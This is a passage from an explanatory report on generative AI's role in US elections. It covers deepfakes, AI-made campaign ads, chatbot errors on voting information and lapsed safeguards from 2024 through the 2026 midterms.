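| 2. Impersonated election officials | Phishing much as in earlier years; no confirmed AI impersonation | Weak, because private calls and emails rarely reach a tracker |
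| 3. False voting information | The Biden robocalls, and wrong answers from chatbots | Strong that both happened; weak on lost votes. The Fulcrum saw no sign of a discernible effect on the primary |
| 4. Targeted disinformation | AI in 39 of 90 foreign interference cases, including an effort aimed at pro-Ukraine Americans and copycat news sites | Fairly strong for foreign use of AI; weak for messages tailored to many small groups |
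| 5. Mass records requests | No documented AI-written flood | Very weak either way, since nobody was counting |
| 6. Last-minute deepfake of a candidate | Biden's cloned voice two days before a primary; no known equivalent that upset the general election | Fairly strong for national races, weaker for local ones |
| 7. Real material dismissed as fake | Trump's claim about the crowd, and Robinson's denial | Strong that politicians tried it; weak on whether it worked |
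| 8. False stories about the count after Election Day | A quick result, with no long dispute over the presidential count | Weak, because the situation Linzer and Harper feared hardly arose |

CDT had expected more deception because AI made it cheaper to produce. Foreign groups did try using AI, but Microsoft's analysts observed in August 2024 that many had gone back to simple edits, misleading captions and false information carrying trusted logos. The likely reason, according to Jackson and Conroy, is that producing a message was seldom the hard part, since voters already ignored most political texts and hung up on most robocalls. One of their interviewees said, "Unless AI can pretend to be your brother, the call doesn't matter."

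## 2025 and 2026: the argument against relaxing, and the midterm elections

After a year without an AI catastrophe, companies, governments and funders had a reason to move on. Linzer argued against this in her parts of the March 2025 report she wrote with colleagues. She accepted that people had overstated the risk in 2024, but thought they were now taking too much comfort from how the year had gone.

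### A high bar and a quick result

People had mostly judged AI by whether it changed who won. Linzer objected that almost nothing short of a single fake that upended an election could meet that standard. A fake that sent a few hundred people to the wrong polling place would not have counted, although American elections can be decided by margins that small. The media researcher Daniel Trielli told News From The States that small shifts in behaviour matter more in the United States partly because voting is optional, so people can stay at home.

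Linzer also thought the country had been lucky. She had feared a long, contested count and certification, when nobody knows who has won and any clip of a ballot box can pass for evidence. Donald Trump won quickly, so that period never came. She warned that later elections, especially close ones, might not be so uneventful.

This is a good reason not to treat 2024 as a full test, but a weaker reason to fear AI in particular. The dispute over the 2020 count did its damage with almost no AI. AI might add speed, since somebody could fake footage from a county while it was still counting votes. No American presidential election has yet tested this.

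### Three harms that trackers mostly miss

Counting separate incidents works better for fake robocalls than for a gradual loss of trust. Christina Walker, who worked on Purdue's database, told Linzer that the harm from a deepfake is harder to pin down than the harm from a crashed self-driving car. Linzer named three harms that the counts largely leave out.

The first is poorer access to reliable information. A voter might read the wrong date and miss the election. Even if nobody deceives the voter, so much junk might surround the right answer that finding it takes time and knowledge many people don't have. Linzer called this highly plausible and difficult to measure. It also depends on whether anybody sees the junk. The experts she interviewed agreed that AI makes material easier to create, but not that it makes material easier to spread. Linzer gave one example of an attempt to spread it,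 in which an X account frequently posted AI images of France's new prime minister under a single hashtag in early 2024 to gain visibility.

The second harm is the liar's dividend. Besides Mark Robinson's denial in North Carolina, Linzer cited an Indian politician who in 2023 blamed AI for three damaging audio recordings. Experts concluded that at least two were authentic. Neither case shows how many voters believed the politician. Researchers can count such denials, as Purdue did, but they can't measure how much politicians benefit from them.

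The third harm concerns people who aren't fooled. Linzer's example is an AI image of Kamala Harris in a communist uniform. Hardly anyone would take it for a photograph, but it may make it a little easier for someone who already thinks Harris is a radical to keep thinking so and to dismiss information that doesn't fit. Psychologists have long described this tendency as confirmation bias and motivated reasoning. Linzer asked whether large volumes of synthetic images make it worse, but left the question to future research. If they do, the satire and memes that filled the trackers are more harmful than they look.

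All three harms are slow and hard to see, so Linzer's case is difficult to refute. That is a reason to treat it as tentative until someone measures one of the harms.

### The objection that persuasion is hard

*Don't Panic (Yet)*, which Simon and Altay wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the main reasons for doubting that AI will change elections much. Mass persuasion is difficult with any technology. Campaigns struggle to reach the people they most want, and messages that AI tailors to small groups have had limited effect. Voters' economic, cultural and personal circumstances influence their choices more than AI content does. Simon and Altay see the alarm over AI as part of a recurring "cycle of technology panics", and worry that it distracts from larger threats to elections.

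Linzer agrees with much of this. She wrote that generative AI is "not entirely transformative" and that content nobody sees has little or no effect. Her interviewees at Purdue had included ordinary photo edits in their database because they didn't want deepfakes to crowd out older kinds of deception. Both sides also think people overestimated AI's effect in 2024.

Linzer and Simon and Altay draw different conclusions. Simon and Altay's evidence is mostly about changing people's minds, and much of what worries Linzer doesn't require that. A false registration deadline can stop someone from voting without changing which candidate they prefer, and the liar's dividend works best on supporters who want an excuse to keep believing. Simon and Altay could fairly reply that if fakes mostly reassure people who have already decided, the election result should barely change. Linzer would have to answer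 that trust matters apart from results, since a losing side that rejects a correct count can do serious damage.

The dispute over targeting is more direct. The NYU team feared that companies would remove safeguards before the worst uses of AI-powered targeting had arrived. Simon and Altay doubt that such targeting works well. The evidence from 2024 doesn't settle this, because campaigns seldom showed outsiders which messages they had sent to whom.

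### The safeguards that lapsed

Part of Linzer's argument was that companies were cutting back while the tools were improving. The AI Elections Accord had expired. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, which it had set up after the 2016 election, and stop reducing the reach of posts containing misinformation. Google decided against adding fact-checks to search results and videos in the European Union. The extra money and press attention that had come with the "year of elections" ended too.

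The federal government also withdrew much of its support. CDT (2025) criticised CISA's decision to cut funding for key election security infrastructure in an unsigned November email to supporters, and described its work with other specialists to identify the gaps. According to the Brennan Center, the FBI closed a task force that investigated foreign deception and shared its findings with state and local officials and social media companies. The national intelligence office scaled back its Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had helped uncover foreign operations in earlier elections, and moved many of the centre's duties to other offices.

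It is hard to know what the Accord prevented, and so what was lost when it ended. The effect of the federal cuts is easier to assess. Federal agencies had traced the fake Bucks County ballot video to a foreign government, which a county office can't do by itself. The Brennan Center reported that 75% of local election officials had received no additional state or local resources to make up for the cuts.

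### What Linzer recommended in March 2025

Most of Linzer's recommendations were for companies. Linzer said social media companies should ensure their rules on political advertising and election interference cover AI material, check how well they enforce those rules, and pay for independent fact-checking. Before replacing fact-checking with labels written by users, they should fund researchers to evaluate how fast, widespread and biased the labels are. AI developers should limit how campaigns use demographic data for targeting. Linzer also wanted companies to direct users to authoritative voting information, test their election policies in languages other than English, and publish advertising data in a form that software can read.

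She asked funders to stop encouraging similar groups to compete for grants, because competitors have little reason to share information. She also said civil society groups should agree on what words like "deepfake" mean and avoid recirculating the fakes they collect, for instance by watermarking the copies in their databases.

None of this was addressed to election officials, which makes sense for a study of journalists, academics and nonprofits. One source of advice for them was CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026), a collaboration with Arizona State University and the Elections Group. It urged election staff to learn the terminology and the tools before the midterms.

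The advice to companies also relied on their goodwill. By the end of 2025, Harper had told Route Fifty that the political incentives for companies to act were "not strong right now".

### "Countdown to the Midterms"

Later in 2025, Linzer and Harper wrote in *Countdown to the Midterms* that AI had changed how governments, campaigns, companies and civil society worked in 2024 without causing the catastrophe some had feared. They added that this success "should not be mistaken for stability."

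In its November email, CDT made the same argument and said that the norms restraining campaigns were "crumbling". It credited company policies with helping to prevent misuse in 2024, whereas Harper had put more weight on campaigns' fear of angering voters. If company policies were the main restraint, stricter ones might restore it in 2026. But if the main restraint was fear of voters, companies could not easily restore it once candidates had seen rivals use deepfakes without a backlash.

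The off-year elections of 2025 offered several such lessons. Route Fifty reported that John Reid, a Republican running for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she declined his debate requests. Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted a deepfake ad that attacked Zohran Mamdani with racist stereotypes, but soon deleted it. Harper also pointed to AI videos from the White House that denigrated protesters and opponents. These cases show that politicians were no longer embarrassed to use deepfakes, but they are hardly evidence that deepfakes win votes, since Reid and Cuomo both lost.

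A case in Utah was more closely related to election administration. Somebody posted an AI-made image of fake election results before the polls had closed, and Lieutenant Governor Deirdre Henderson warned voters on X not to be fooled. The 2024 guides had recommended this sort of quick official correction.

Linzer's most recent public statement on the subject appears to be from that December, when she told Route Fifty that people had seen only the "tip of the iceberg", because the tools were improving and politicians and bad actors were growing more comfortable with them. She said anyone who thought the danger had passed needed to wake up. Linzer was predicting that people would use AI more and that the use would be dangerous. The midterms of November 3, 2026 provide much better evidence about the first prediction than the second.

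### AI advertisements in the midterms

The use of AI in political ads grew. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May 2026. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 by September 4, with just under $80 million spent on them. By mid-October, spending had reached $137 million, according to the project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) gives the comparable figure for the 2024 cycle as $50,000. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the total was more than 3,000 times that of 2024 and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

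These figures measure what campaigns paid to show the ads, and a campaign might have spent the same money on ads without AI. They also count an ad with a synthetic background along with one that shows an opponent saying something they never said. But the project considers its total too low, because it finds ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals. All three methods could miss a well-made fake with no label. The readable advertising data that Linzer had requested might have helped, at least if companies had marked the AI material.

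The content had changed as well. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a realistic fake video of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. He appeared to call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Campaigns had mostly avoided such videos in 2024, but now a national party committee was openly releasing one.

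Other ads were closer to the Harris image that had interested Linzer. One showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". Some viewers probably believed them, but ads like these can also work as cartoons.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had produced them. The number of states with laws on AI in political ads rose from 26 in late 2025 to more than 30 by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). The most common type of law requires a label. Most of the unlabelled videos may still have been legal, because many states had no such law and the existing laws covered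 different things.

Nobody seems to have measured how the ads affected votes, but the results give no sign of a large effect. El-Sayed won his race. Republican groups ran nine-tenths of the AI ads that year, yet Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, describes a "massive Democratic sweep" of congressional and state races. Marwick attributes the sweep to the cost of living, Trump's unpopularity and the war on Iran, among other things, which fits Simon and Altay's view of what influences voters. Still, an ad can reduce a candidate's vote without changing who wins, and Republicans might have done worse without the ads. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see them.

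### Chatbots as a source of voting information

Chatbots became a much more common source of information after CDT tested them in 2024. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users used them to search for information. Xinhua describes a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. About twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary, which appears whether or not the person wanted a chatbot's help. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

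For the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group asked seven chatbots real voter questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results, which NPR had reported the day before the election. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

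The 5.9% figure looks like a large improvement on CDT's 2024 test, in which a quarter of answers could have deprived someone of their vote, but some of the difference probably comes from easier questions. AI may also do worse on longer tasks. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found basic errors at rates of up to 48%, though that is only the worst result. Even with a lower error rate, AI can mislead more people if many more ask it questions. None of these tests shows how many voters acted on a wrong answer.

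The Brennan Center tested chatbots from February to August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even items they had made themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a suspicious clip is real may therefore get a confident wrong answer.

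The midterms also brought a problem that CDT had not warned about in 2024. When NPR pressed five chatbots to say whom to vote for, four produced lists of candidates. Eric Wilson, the director of a conservative group that studied which sources language models cite, told The Atlantic, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now." Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a platform that tracks what the models say about candidates and recommends ways to influence it.

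### Impersonation and the count

There is much less evidence about fake election officials. PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026) cites the security company Check Point, which found about 1,300 new web addresses containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January 2026. Many of these could belong to candidates, clubs or news sites. A false election website could easily go unnoticed among so many real ones, but these figures don't show how many people built one.

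OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. This was the best-documented impersonation of the season. Ahmed writes that legitimate outlets published some of the stories. This goes further than copying a news site's logo, because readers see the story in a real publication.

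Some company safeguards returned for the 2026 midterms. *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) describes the leading AI developers reviving war rooms, temporary teams that watch for abuse around an election. Linzer had criticized this kind of approach in March 2025, complaining that companies concentrate their resources in a short period around election day although the risks last longer.

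Linzer feared a long, disputed count. That depends on a close result, and a sweep makes such a count unlikely at the national level. Individual House or local races may still have been close enough to dispute. But for the second national election in a row, the overall result was too clear to show what AI fakes would do while the country waited to learn who had won.
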